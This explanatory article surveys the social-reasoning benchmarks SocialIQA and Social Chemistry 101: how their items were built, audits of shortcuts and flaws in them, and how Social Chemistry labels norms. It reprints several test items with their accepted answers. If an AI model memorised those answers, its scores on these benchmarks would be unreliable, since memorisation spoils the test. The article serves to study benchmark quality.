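# Static tests of social reasoning, such as SocialIQA and Social Chemistry, and their limits for multi-turn conversation

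## What do SocialIQA and Social Chemistry ask of a model?

SocialIQA and Social Chemistry 101 are two collections of short English texts about everyday social life. Overlapping teams of researchers published them in 2019 and 2020. SocialIQA consists of multiple-choice questions about why people do things, how they feel and what they will do next. Social Chemistry consists of short judgments of conduct, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Researchers have used both to study how well language models understand the way people deal with one another. A language model, the kind of program that chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on, learns from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next.

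Social commonsense is everyday knowledge of what people want, feel and do, and of what others expect of them. It lets people guess, for example, that the winner of a wrestling match feels boastful rather than ashamed. Theory of mind, a term from psychology, is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, and to use that to predict their actions. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, give the example of a person who is out of the room while someone moves a pen. She will probably look where she last saw it. Predicting this requires distinguishing where she believes the pen is from where it actually is.

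A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. In a static benchmark, researchers fix every input in advance, so the model's answers don't affect later questions. In an interactive benchmark, the model exchanges turns (single contributions to a conversation) with a partner whose replies depend on the model's output. SocialIQA is a static benchmark, and so is a test that presents situations from Social Chemistry to a model one at a time.

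### A SocialIQA item

An item in a static benchmark consists of a situation, a question about it and an accepted answer. *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with this situation: "Tracy had accidentally pressed upon Austin in the small elevator and it was awkward." The model has to say why Tracy did this, choosing from "get very close to Austin", "squeeze into the elevator" and "get flirty with Austin". The accepted answer is "squeeze into the elevator".

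Readers have to infer that the elevator was crowded and that Tracy was trying to get in, because the situation mentions neither. They know from experience that small elevators fill up, that people who push into a full one end up touching strangers, and that most of them find it embarrassing. The word "accidentally" rules out the other two answers, because each makes the contact Tracy's purpose. "Get very close to Austin" accurately describes what happened but isn't Tracy's motive, so a model that only matched answers to the scene could easily choose it. The item is slightly odd because it asks for the reason behind an accident, though people answer it without trouble. The accepted answer explains what Tracy was doing when the accident happened. *Towards Social AI* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on machines that interpret social interaction, uses the same item to illustrate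 reasoning from an event back to its cause.

Other items are about what follows an event. In one, Alex spills freshly made food all over the floor, and the model has to choose what Alex will want to do next: mop up, taste the food, or run around in the mess. In another, Robin plays the hero fighting the villain in a school play, and the model has to choose how others would feel. The correct answer is that they hope Robin will succeed. Other questions cover what someone needed to do beforehand, what will happen to someone, or how to describe a person who acted in a certain way.

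Many items also require the model to keep track of each person's role. In one that Sap, Le Bras and colleagues reprint, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children for the summer, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. The accepted answer is to let Aubrey know that the help is appreciated. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, chose saving up for a vacation, which is a sensible plan for Aubrey, who is earning the money, rather than for Tracy.

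A model's accuracy on SocialIQA is the share of items on which it chooses the accepted answer. Random guessing among the three options gets about a third of them right. The accepted answers come from crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks through an online marketplace (here Amazon Mechanical Turk), and Sap and colleagues kept only items on which a majority of them agreed. A "correct" answer is therefore the one that most of a small group of readers found most plausible. This hardly matters for the elevator example, but it might for a question about how a person would feel after a quarrel.

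### A Social Chemistry situation

An entry in Social Chemistry also starts from a situation, but it has no question. In the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, one situation reads "not eating the food my coworkers wife made". A crowdworker responded, "It's rude to refuse a meal someone made for you." Forbes, Hwang and colleagues call such a sentence a rule-of-thumb in *Social Chemistry 101*. It combines an action (refusing a meal someone made for you) with a judgment of that action (it's rude).

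Another crowdworker then gave the rule labels, which are tags usually chosen from a fixed list. The worker rated refusing the meal as bad, the second-worst grade on a five-step scale, and marked it as legal. They also recorded some cultural pressure against refusing and placed the matter under care and harm, one of five broad areas of moral concern. Finally, they estimated that roughly 75 to 90 percent of people would agree with the rule, which was a guess because nobody had polled people.

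To get from the situation to the rule, a model has to infer that someone made the lunch for the narrator and that turning it down may hurt the cook. It also has to identify the general kind of action, which would include refusing a neighbour's soup or an aunt's cake, and then judge how serious it is. "Rude" fits this case, while "illegal" would be absurd and "fine" would miss why the story is worth telling.

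A rule can fit a situation more or less well, which a multiple-choice key cannot easily capture. Forbes and colleagues trained a language model to write rules-of-thumb for situations and compared its output with what people had written. For a story whose narrator had tattooed a boyfriend in his sleep, the human rule was that you should never put a permanent mark on someone without their consent, while the model's was that it is wrong to do something that could hurt your significant other. The model's rule is true but would apply equally well to many other stories, and it received a C+ for being too generic in the slides of a talk on the dataset.

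A situation can also have several rules that conflict. In one example, the narrator asks their boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex. One rule allows people to ask a partner to stop doing something that makes them uncomfortable. Another reads "It's not right to tell another person who to spend time with." Under a third, the boyfriend should make sure that his partner does not feel less important than the ex. The dataset keeps all three and does not indicate which should take precedence.

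### Two different tasks

SocialIQA mostly tests whether a model can explain and predict social events, including what caused an event, what the people involved feel, and what they are likely to do. Social Chemistry tests evaluation, meaning what people think of an action and how strongly. A model can be good at one without being good at the other. It might correctly identify why Tracy bumped into Austin but fail to judge whether Tracy owes Austin an apology. Or it might have learned that refusing food is rude without being able to predict that the cook will be disappointed and stop offering.

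They also differ in what they count as an answer. SocialIQA accepts one option per item and rejects the rest, so any two models that take it receive comparable scores. Social Chemistry is not a multiple-choice exam, and Forbes and colleagues did not publish it as one. They offered it as material for training models to reason about norms and for studying how well they do so. Later researchers turned it into tests of their own design:

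- *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses 400 rules-of-thumb, for each of which the dataset holds labels from 50 people, to study how language models perceive norms.
- *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines whether a model's verdict shifts when the narrator's action comes with an emotion attached. Its main analysis concentrates on 4,678 situations whose norms are contested.
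- *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an accuracy on Social Chemistry, which is possible only after someone has decided which label counts as the right one.

"The model's score on Social Chemistry" therefore has no settled meaning until one knows which of these tests the model took.

Of SocialIQA's 37,588 items, 33,410 are for training. Researchers use them for fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model has been trained on tens of thousands of solved items in the same format before the test, while a model without fine-tuning may have been given a handful in its instructions or none. Two SocialIQA scores may therefore come from models with very different amounts of training on the task.

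### Related tests

Both datasets belong to a larger family of static tests. ToMi (2019) consists of computer-generated stories in which somebody moves an object, often while another person is away. The model has to answer questions such as where the other person will look for the object. The pattern comes from the Sally-Anne experiment in child psychology, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will search. Most children under three point to the box, according to *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018). *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines false-belief stories of this sort with seven other tasks from psychology, such as taking a hint or noticing a faux pas, in 2,860 multiple-choice questions. Scruples (2020) tests judgments about who is morally in the right in an everyday conflict. ETHICS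 (2020) also tests moral judgments, and in its commonsense part the model has to label a described action acceptable or unacceptable.

### Why researchers wanted such tests

Around 2019, language models were improving quickly at many reading tasks but still made mistakes about things people find too obvious to mention. Sap and colleagues partly attribute this to the training text. Writers leave out what readers already know, so a model trained only on text gets little direct evidence of it. For example, few writers would state that a person who has spilled dinner on the floor doesn't want to run around in it.

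Sap and colleagues wanted a commonsense test that was both large and social, and none of the tests available at the time was both. The Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a model works out what a pronoun refers to, had 273 sentences, and COPA, a test of causes and effects, had 1,000 questions. Experts had written both with care, but neither was large enough to train the models of the day. CommonsenseQA had 12,000 questions, but they dealt mostly with facts and physical things, such as where one would not want a fox. Sap and colleagues also had practical uses in mind, such as an assistant in an older person's home that would call for help when that person falls.

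Forbes and colleagues used a short example to motivate Social Chemistry. They gave language models the opening of a story in which a roommate uses the blender at 5am, and asked them to finish the sentence "I was…". GPT-2 XL's narrator was amazed that such a thing was possible. GPT-3's narrator once banged on the door and yelled for quiet, as most people would expect, but on another try was so excited that he or she went for a run at 5:15 and wept with joy. The models wrote fluent sentences but did not reliably grasp the norm against making noise while others sleep. These models are long out of date, and a current assistant would be unlikely to make the same mistake, but the example shows why a catalogue of ordinary norms seemed useful.

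People now talk to language models at length. *Social Arena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence, lists mental health counselling, companionship and tutoring among the models' uses. In all of these, the model has to respond to how the person reacts to what it said. The older tests involve very little of this. *LongSocialBench* (2026) describes SocialIQA, ToMi and ToMBench as generally using short or localized interactions, and *SocialVeil* (2026) contrasts static tests such as SocialIQA with interactive ones such as SOTOPIA, in which models pursue social goals over many turns.

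Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, describe the difference as one between observing and taking part. In a static benchmark, the model reasons about other people in a story that stays the same whatever it answers. In conversation, its own words help decide what happens next. Suppose the model were in Tracy's place in that elevator. Knowing the reason for the bump would help somewhat, but the model would still have to say something to Austin. A joke might put him at ease or annoy him, depending on what he is like, and the model would have to notice his reaction and respond to it.

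Sap, Le Bras and colleagues called the abilities that SocialIQA and ToMi measure "necessary but not sufficient" for theory of mind. This leaves open how well a good score predicts whether a model can hold a conversation. The score could be strong evidence if conversation draws mainly on the same knowledge, but less so if most of the difficulty lies in using that knowledge while the other person keeps responding. Gong and colleagues found that gains on static tests do not always carry over to conversation, so researchers need to check the connection case by case.

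## How are SocialIQA's questions and wrong answers made?

A SocialIQA score is good evidence of social knowledge only if a model can't reach it some other way. In a multiple-choice test, the model would most likely do so by recognising the wrong options, or distractors, from how they are written. People who invent false answers tend to leave traces, such as negations or a more negative tone, and a model that has seen thousands of solved items can learn to spot them. Researchers call these traces annotation artifacts, and they let a model pick the right answer without reasoning about the situation. Sap and colleagues designed SocialIQA to reduce such artifacts, and the most unusual part of their procedure is how they obtained distractors.

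### From an event to a question

The situations come from ATOMIC, a collection of about 24,000 short events that Sap and other researchers published in 2019. ATOMIC is a knowledge graph, so it stores knowledge as labelled links between phrases. Each link connects an event, with placeholders for the people, to an inference about it, and the label is one of nine kinds of inference. For example, the label for PersonX's character links "PersonX pays for PersonY's ___" to "generous". Other labels cover an event's causes and its effects on PersonX and other people (for instance, PersonY may want to see PersonX again).

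The spilled-food item began as the ATOMIC event "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor". A crowdworker earned 35 cents for turning it into a proper sentence with a name and an object, "Alex spilled food all over the floor."

A program then generated questions from templates for the nine kinds of inference, skipping any kind for which ATOMIC had no entries. A worker received the sentence about Alex with one of these questions and expanded the sentence into a longer context, in which the spill "made a huge mess". The worker could also edit the question to make it more specific, and in this case it became "What will Alex want to do next?" The same worker wrote two right answers, including "mop up", and two wrong ones. Sap and colleagues wanted the wrong answers to be subtly incorrect but match the right ones in topic, length and style.

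The templates make the questions fairly uniform. Twenty-nine percent are about what someone will want to do next, and another 21 percent are about how someone will feel.

### Right answers to a different question

Two more wrong answers came from a technique that Sap and colleagues call question-switching. They showed workers the same context about Alex with a different question, "What did Alex need to do before this?", and asked for two right answers. The workers' answers included "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat", which both make sense as things that came before the spill. Sap and colleagues then used them as wrong answers to the original question about what Alex will want to do next. "Have slippery hands" is clearly wrong there, but "get ready to eat" is more debatable, since Alex may well still be hungry after dropping dinner.

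The technique should remove artifacts because the people who wrote these answers were trying to answer correctly, so they had no reason to add a "not" or to make the answer unpleasant or silly. Their answers also fit the context, so a model can't rule them out as belonging to another story. "Have slippery hands" is wrong because it doesn't answer the question asked, and a model has to work out the order of events to see that.

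Another item shows how this can mislead a model. Remy gives her account to Skylar, the concierge, to check into a hotel. The question asks what Remy will want to do next. Sap and colleagues tested BERT-large, a Google language model they had fine-tuned on SocialIQA, on this item. The model chose "arrive at a hotel", which Remy must already have done, over "get the key from Skylar". Sap and colleagues don't label the source of each distractor, but "arrive at a hotel" would be a good answer to a question about what Remy did beforehand.

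They also tested whether switched answers resemble right answers in emotional tone. A published word list gave them ratings for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much control it suggests). They averaged the ratings over all the right answers, all the switched answers and all the handwritten wrong answers, and compared the averages using Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other group) ÷ standard deviation

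The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary, so d compares the gap between two groups' averages with the spread within the groups. Suppose the average valence was 0.60 for right answers and 0.58 for switched answers, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Then d would be 0.1, and the two groups would overlap almost completely. Researchers conventionally call a d below 0.2 small.

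Switched answers differed little from right answers, with an effect size (d) of at most 0.1 in either direction. Handwritten wrong answers differed clearly more from right ones in valence and dominance, which would be expected if people make false answers more negative. All three groups were about equal in arousal. Other word lists for sentiment and emotion showed similarly small gaps between switched and right answers.

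This is decent evidence about tone, but other features can also reveal whether an answer is right. In one development item, Kai hands back Will's computer after using it to buy something from Amazon, and the model has to say what Kai will want to do next. The options are "wanted to save money on shipping", "wait for the package" and "wait for the computer". The shipping option is in the wrong tense and explains why Kai did something. A reader could rule it out without knowing anything about Kai, and a word list that rates pleasantness would not detect the problem. Switching questions avoids the traces left by writing deliberately false answers, but it risks producing answers that don't fit the question's grammar.

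Researchers have measured this trade-off on Social-IQ, a separate dataset from SocialIQA. It consists of videos of social interactions, with about six questions per video, according to *DeSIQ* (2023), a study of its biases. A later benchmark uses questions from the second version, Social-IQ 2.0, but replaces some distractors with right answers to other questions about the same video. de Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering*, gave 1,264 of the altered items to four small language models without the video. All four models chose the right answer on 42.4 percent of the items, compared with 39.2 percent with the original distractors, so the swap made the items slightly easier for models given only text. But it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni, which was given the video and sound, from 84.7 to 74.8 percent. Some of the replacement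 distractors were also correct for the new question, which made those items invalid.

SocialIQA should suffer less from this problem. When Sap and colleagues reused an answer to another question as a wrong answer, they chose a question that called for a similar kind of inference, whereas the video benchmark used answers to any other question about the same clip. Sap and colleagues also had people check the finished items.

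### Choosing and checking the options

At this point each question had two right answers and four wrong ones. Sap and colleagues picked one right answer at random and kept the two wrong answers it entailed least. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Mop up" comes close to entailing "clean the floor", so if "mop up" were the right answer, this rule would tend to remove "clean the floor" from the wrong answers and keep the question from having two right answers.

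The rule doesn't require an item to mix handwritten and switched distractors. The wrong options in the finished spilled-food item are "taste the food" and "run around in the mess". Both seem to be handwritten, and "have slippery hands" is gone. If they are, question-switching supplied neither of this item's wrong options, and the same may be true of many other items.

Three workers then answered each item as if taking the test, and five more did so for items in the development and test sets. Researchers use the development set, or dev set, to compare versions of a model while building it, and keep the test set for the final score. Sap and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 for this task. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected from guessing, divided by one minus that expected agreement. Two people who pick at random among three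 options will agree a third of the time, so a kappa of 0.70 means that the workers agreed on roughly 80 percent of items. That is good agreement, though reasonable people still chose different answers on about a fifth of items.

The last step was a light form of adversarial filtering. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out answers by their style, and used it to remove the easier items from the dev and test sets. Filtering the training set the same way made no significant difference to performance, so they left those items in. The final dataset has 33,410 training items, 1,954 dev items and 2,224 test items. All contexts that grew out of the same ATOMIC event went into the same set, so a model can't be trained on one version of Alex's spill and tested on another.

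An option's length is little help in picking the right answer. In the training set, right answers average 3.65 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrong ones 3.58.

### What a model can do with the options alone

To check for remaining artifacts, Sap and colleagues tested whether BERT-large could still find the right answers on the dev set with the situation hidden.

| What BERT-large received | Accuracy |
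|---|---|
| Context, question and options | 66.0% |
| Question and options | 52.7% |
| Context and options | 52.1% |
| Options only | 45.5% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% |

A model shown only the answer options, without the context or the question, still scored 12 points above chance. With almost 2,000 items, that gap is far too large to be luck. The options therefore carry information about the right answer, and neither question-switching nor filtering removed it.

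Some of that information may be harmless. Anyone who reads "mop up", "taste the food" and "run around in the mess" can guess that somebody spilled something, and choosing "mop up" on that basis takes ordinary social knowledge. Other items look more vulnerable. In one, Kai fetches Carson's tools because Carson can't get them, and the model has to say how Carson would feel. The options are "inconvenienced", "grateful" and "angry". The right answer is the only pleasant one, so a model could find it by picking the odd one out. (BERT-large, given the whole item, still got it wrong.)

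These scores don't establish that artifacts account for 45.5 of the 66.0 points, or for the 12 points above chance, because they don't show whether the model answered the same items correctly both times. The items it answered correctly both times could make up anywhere from 11.5 to 45.5 percent of all items, or about 17 to 69 percent of those it answered correctly with everything in view. Even on these shared items, the model may have used a shortcut when it saw only the options and the story when it had one.

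The middle rows of the table suggest that BERT-large made some use of the story. Adding the question to the options raised its accuracy by 7.2 points, and adding the context instead raised it by 6.6. Adding both raised it by 20.5 points, well over the sum of the separate gains. Presumably many items require a model to combine the two. Switched answers would be expected to require this, because they are true of the context and only the question makes them wrong.

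Kejriwal and Shen later gave more reason for suspicion in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?* (2020). They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on each of five commonsense benchmarks and tested it on all of them. It answered 76.9 percent of SocialIQA's dev items correctly after training on SocialIQA, but only 49 to 53 percent after training on any of the other four. Kejriwal and Shen thought the most plausible explanation was that the model had picked up biases in the datasets. Alternatively, the other benchmarks, one of which is about household objects, may not teach a model much about how people feel.

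However, an experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests that BERT-large learned something useful from SocialIQA besides its quirks. They trained the model on SocialIQA and then on COPA, the small expert-written test of causes and effects. Training on SocialIQA first raised its average COPA score from 75.0 to 80.1 percent. The writing habits of SocialIQA's crowdworkers should be of little help on COPA, but practice with multiple-choice questions may explain part of the gain.

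### The comparison with HellaSwag

An audit of HellaSwag, another commonsense benchmark, used a more thorough version of the test. A HellaSwag item describes the start of an activity and offers four ways for it to continue. The right ending comes from a real text, while the wrong ones come from the original GPT, a 2018 language model that wrote much worse than current ones. For example, one wrong ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car.

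In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025, revised 2026), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues asked ten models to choose an ending without seeing the description. They compared each choice with the one the same model had made on that item when it could see the description, a comparison missing from the SocialIQA figures. On average, about 68 percent of the choices stayed the same. All ten models got the same 18 percent of items right without the description.

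Many of the choices that stayed the same without the description were wrong. Models sometimes do well on a benchmark because its items were in their training data, which is called contamination. Memorised answers would explain why a model keeps its right choices without the description, but not why it keeps wrong ones. Chizhov and colleagues attribute the unchanged choices mostly to the endings themselves. The language model they used to annotate the dataset marked 85 percent of the items as having implausible wrong endings.

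People wrote SocialIQA's distractors, which are rarely this bad, so the 68 percent figure can't be assumed to apply to SocialIQA. It also isn't comparable to BERT-large's 45.5 percent, which is a share of right answers, because it counts every unchanged choice, right or wrong.

Chizhov and colleagues packaged their checks as a tool called BenCheck. It removes or replaces the prompt, compares the lengths of the options, looks for grammatical errors, checks whether right answers favour a position in the list, and swaps the right answer for "none of the above". They ran it on three other benchmarks, though not on SocialIQA:

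- On PIQA, which is about practical tasks such as removing soap scum, the model Gemma 3 12B got 86 percent right with the prompt and 77 percent without it. Guessing would give 50 percent.
- Global PIQA is a manually corrected, multilingual relative of PIQA. On its English part, accuracy fell only from 85 to 80 percent, even though the writing was cleaner.
- On Winogrande, where the options are single words, accuracy fell from 59 percent to 50 percent, which is chance.

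The Winogrande result makes sense because a single word gives a model very little to judge. SocialIQA's options are short phrases, which can contain more clues to the right answer.

### Audits of SocialIQA's own items

Two groups have examined SocialIQA item by item. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and included 1,000 items from SocialIQA's dev set. It used language models to look for three kinds of flaw: items that appear word for word online, options that allow a shortcut, and breaches of 19 rules educators follow when writing exam questions.

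Balepur and colleagues' test for shortcuts tries to separate harmless clues from harmful ones. They gave three strong models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, only the answer options and had them choose an answer and guess the question. When a correct choice came with a correct guess at the question, they treated this as legitimate reasoning, like working out from "mop up" that there had been a spill. When a correct choice came with a different question, they counted the item as having a shortcut. By this standard, 23 percent of the SocialIQA items had one, the highest share among the 12 benchmarks.

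That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that has the wrong idea of the question but guesses the right answer looks exactly like one using a shortcut, and lucky guesses are common with only three options. They are less common on benchmarks with four or five options, which may partly explain why SocialIQA had the highest figure. The judge model also made mistakes, and agreed with human annotators on 82 percent of a validation sample drawn from all the benchmarks. More tellingly, ten current models did no better on the SocialIQA items with supposed shortcuts than on the rest, averaging about 80 percent on both. Whatever helped BERT-large in 2019, shortcuts of this kind don't seem to be inflating recent scores by much.

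Balepur and colleagues found almost none of the items online. Their search missed many copies that human annotators could find, so their result doesn't rule out contamination.

The writing was a bigger problem. About 95 percent of the SocialIQA items broke at least two of the 19 rules, which include having exactly one best answer, using clear language and making every option fit the question grammatically. "Wanted to save money on shipping" would break the grammar rule. But some of the rules suit SocialIQA badly. One forbids text that isn't needed to answer the question, and Balepur and colleagues illustrate it with a story in which Alex takes Sasha's daughter to the playground, followed by "What will Sasha want to do next?" The extra detail would be clutter in a school exam, but deciding which details matter is arguably part of the task in a test of social reasoning.

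The other audit, *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* by Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2026), covered SocialIQA, ToMi and a test about faux pas. Mousavi and colleagues used five language models to help find suspect items, had people annotate them, and found duplicated items, ambiguous wording and implausible answers. Kejriwal and Shen reprint an item with this kind of ambiguity, in which Quinn cries because nobody loves them and the model has to say whether Quinn would feel "depressed", "lonley" (sic) or "all alone". It's hard to see what preferring one of these answers would show about a model.

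Flaws like this lower scores, unlike artifacts, which raise them. In Balepur and colleagues' sample, the ten models averaged 97 percent on the SocialIQA items that broke fewer than two writing rules and 79 percent on the rest. Only about 50 items broke so few rules, and they may have been easier for other reasons. Still, when a current model misses a SocialIQA item, a flaw in the item may well be the cause.

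## How does Social Chemistry 101 record a social norm?

Many of SocialIQA's problems come from its incorrect answer options. Social Chemistry has no such options because its workers wrote and labelled rules-of-thumb instead of multiple-choice questions. The reliability of its data therefore depends on how the workers worded the rules and understood each label. Forbes and colleagues set out to describe what people think of one another's conduct, not to settle what is right.

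### Writing a rule

Forbes and colleagues gave workers one-sentence situations, most often the titles of Reddit posts, and the workers wrote one to five rules inspired by each. They were asked to explain good and bad behaviour as they would to a five-year-old, and were shown examples of acceptable and unacceptable rules.

Every rule needed both a judgment and an action. For a situation about somebody telling their husband not to buy his dream boat, "It's mean to squash someone's dreams" is acceptable, but "Boats are expensive" isn't because it contains no judgment. The rule also had to be relevant to the situation, so a rule about pointing at strangers wouldn't be acceptable for a story about uninviting a friend from a wedding. Readers also had to be able to understand the rule without the situation. "It makes them feel bad" doesn't meet this requirement because readers couldn't tell who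 "them" refers to.

The hardest requirement to check was that a rule be neither too specific nor too vague. If the situation is that someone didn't tip a cashier last Tuesday, a rule that mentions last Tuesday is too specific to apply to any other case. "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague, because it has little to do with cashiers. Forbes and colleagues preferred "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores". They also asked workers to express a different idea in each rule, so a worker who had written that skipping chores is irresponsible wasn't supposed to add that doing them is responsible.

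The workers wrote 292,000 rules from 104,000 situations, or nearly three per situation. The rules average ten words, and about 260,000 of them are unique. Because each rule makes sense by itself, researchers can easily separate it from its situation, as they have for later tests.

### Several rules for one situation

Forbes and colleagues illustrate the scheme with the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me", for which they give four rules.

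| Rule | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|
| It is unacceptable to injure a person. | The narrator |
| People should not steal from others. | The friend |
| It is bad to betray a friend. | The friend |
| It is OK to want to take revenge. | The narrator |

Two of the rules are criticisms of the friend and one is a criticism of the narrator, and all three can be true because they are about different people. The rule about betrayal also adds an interpretation of the event, that stealing from a friend is worse than ordinary theft. The two rules about the narrator support opposite judgements. They don't strictly contradict each other, because one is about hurting someone and the other about wanting to, but a reader who thinks mainly of the second will be more forgiving of the punch. The dataset doesn't rank the rules, so it contains no overall judgement of the punch.

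Lee and Goldwasser (2022), in *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, used the rules to help predict how particular Reddit users would judge other people's behaviour. They found that many situations in the dataset had only a few rules, and that most of these situations had rules for just one side. In one of their examples, which has rules for both sides, a person at the gym asks someone to stop talking to them. One rule is that it's okay not to want to make new friends at random, and the other is that people are expected to be kind to extroverts who try to chat.

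When a situation had fewer than five rules, Lee and Goldwasser added more by reversing judgments, for example by changing "It is okay" to "It is not okay". This gave their model opposing judgments to choose from, but no worker had written the new rules, and hardly anyone may hold some of them.

### Labelling a rule

Forbes and colleagues call the next step a breakdown. A worker, usually not the one who wrote the rule, separated the action from the judgment and answered questions about both. Forbes and colleagues count 12 attributes, apparently 11 labels plus the written-out action. The table applies them to the rule against injuring a person. The answers in its last column are plausible examples, not taken from the dataset.

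| Attribute | Choices | Plausible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who should heed the rule | Anyone in the situation | The narrator |
| Category of rule | Morality or ethics; social norm; advice; "it is what it is" | Morality or ethics |
| Moral foundations | Care/harm; fairness/cheating; loyalty/betrayal; authority/subversion; sanctity/degradation | Care/harm |
| Expected agreement with the rule | Under 1%; 5–25%; about 50%; 75–90%; over 90% | Over 90% |
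| The action | Free text | Injuring a person |
| Whom the action concerns most | Anyone in the situation | The narrator |
| Whether that person does it | Five steps from "explicitly not" to "explicit" | Explicit |
| Agency | Something you do; something that happens to you | Something you do |
| Social judgment of the action | Very bad; bad; expected/OK; good; very good | Very bad |
| Expected agreement with that judgment | Same five ranges as above | Over 90% |
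| Legality | Illegal; depends or tolerated; legal | Illegal |
| Cultural pressure | Five steps from strong pressure against to strong pressure for | Strong pressure against |

The moral foundations come from a theory in social psychology that traces moral reactions to a few basic concerns. For example, cheating on an exam falls under fairness, and a cheerleader booing their own team falls under loyalty. Workers could choose several foundations or none.

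The category label separates moral rules from other statements. "It's good to take medicine your doctor prescribes" is advice, and "It is nice to be tall" belongs under "it is what it is". Forbes and colleagues were mainly interested in morality and social norms but kept all four categories in their experiments.

One set of labels can combine the rule writer's opinion with the worker's guess about the public and the worker's own experience. For social judgment, workers had to copy the verdict in the rule even if they disagreed with it. They could express doubt only through expected agreement, where they estimated what other people think. They considered the law where they lived when labelling legality, and reported what they or people they knew felt when labelling cultural pressure.

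It is risky to read the social judgment without the label for expected agreement. Forbes and colleagues use "Murdering people is great" as an example of a belief that almost nobody holds. A worker who followed the instructions would have to label murder "good" or "very good", which would look like an endorsement if the worker didn't also mark expected agreement as under 1 percent.

The middle judgment, "expected/OK", is also ambiguous because it covers both what people may do and what they are supposed to do. In the punching example, wanting revenge is OK but not required. Forbes and colleagues give showing up to work on time as an example of the same label, but an employer would insist on it.

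The dataset has 365,000 sets of labels for its 292,000 rules. Some rules have many sets, so at least 70 percent of the rules must have only one. For most rules, then, researchers cannot tell from the dataset whether a second worker would have chosen the same labels.

### Multiplying judgment by agreement

Forbes and colleagues plotted the labels against each other to see whether moral judgment and cultural pressure go together. They coded social judgment from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), coded expected agreement from 0 (almost no one) to 4 (nearly everyone), and multiplied the two:

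x = judgment × agreement

For the rule about refusing a meal that a coworker's wife had made, the worker chose "bad" (−1) and 75 to 90 percent agreement (3). Multiplying the two gives −3, on a scale from −8 (nearly everyone considers it very bad) to 8 (nearly everyone considers it very good).

In most of the Social Chemistry 101 data, people feel cultural pressure to do what others call good and to avoid what others call bad. Illegal actions tend to be both judged very bad and strongly discouraged. But many actions don't fit this pattern. Some are judged clearly good or bad although people feel little pressure about them, and others are judged morally neutral although people feel a lot. This is a good reason to record moral judgment and cultural pressure separately.

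Multiplying the labels is hard to defend because they are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. "Very bad" is not necessarily twice as bad as "bad". In a footnote, Forbes and colleagues call plotting such labels as numbers "an abuse of notation" and say that multiplying two of them is even worse. They offer the plots only as illustrations.

Multiplying the two ratings can give very different norms the same score. An action that nearly everyone considers bad gets −1 × 4 = −4, and so does one that half of people consider very bad (−2 × 2), even though people disagree much more about the second. "Murdering people is great" gets 2 × 0 = 0, the same as an ordinary action that everyone accepts. Some of the points in the middle of the plot that look neutral may therefore represent extreme opinions that hardly anyone shares.

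### The Neural Norm Transformer

Forbes and colleagues also fine-tuned several language models, including GPT-2, BART and T5, to produce rules and labels for new situations. They trained the models in the same way, compared them, and called them all the Neural Norm Transformer. The results below are from 2020, and current models are far more capable.

Let s be a situation, r a rule, a the action in it and b the labels, which divide into those about the rule (b_r) and those about the action (b_a). The aim is to estimate how likely people are to respond to a situation with a particular rule, action and set of labels. This probability splits into two parts:

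p(r, a, b | s) = p(r, b_r | s) × p(a, b_a | r, b_r, s)

The bar means "given". The first part is the probability of the rule and its labels given the situation. The second is the probability of the action and its labels once the rule is known. Predicting the action from the rule is close to copying, since the rule already contains the action, so Forbes and colleagues replaced the second part with a harder task, p(a, b_a | s), in which a model must produce an action from the situation alone. They trained one model for rules and another for actions.

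Social Chemistry 101 represents each training example as a single line of text, with a special symbol for each label, and trains a model to predict the next token in the line. It also includes versions with some fields missing, so the same model learns to write a rule without being given labels, to write one that fits given labels, and to label an existing rule.

They then tested the models in two settings. The difference is easiest to see by splitting the first part of the formula again:

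p(r, b_r | s) = p(b_r | s) × p(r | s, b_r)

In the first setting, the model chooses the labels and then writes a rule to match. In the second, it writes a rule to match labels that a person chose for that situation. This is harder because the model can't pick the labels that are easiest to write for. For example, given the punching story and the label "loyalty/betrayal", it should write about betraying a friend, not about injuring people. The action models were tested in the same two settings.

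Human raters scored each text's relevance to its situation from 1 to 3 and judged whether the text matched its labels. The measure for labels is micro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of correct labels when there is exactly one correct choice. In the table, the relevance scores are for rules, and the other two columns are for actions.

| Source of the text | Relevance, model chooses labels | Relevance, labels given | Social judgment, labels given | Cultural pressure, labels given |
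|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random human-written text | 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Text from the most similar training situation | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 XL, no earlier training | 1.37 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.53 | 2.65 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
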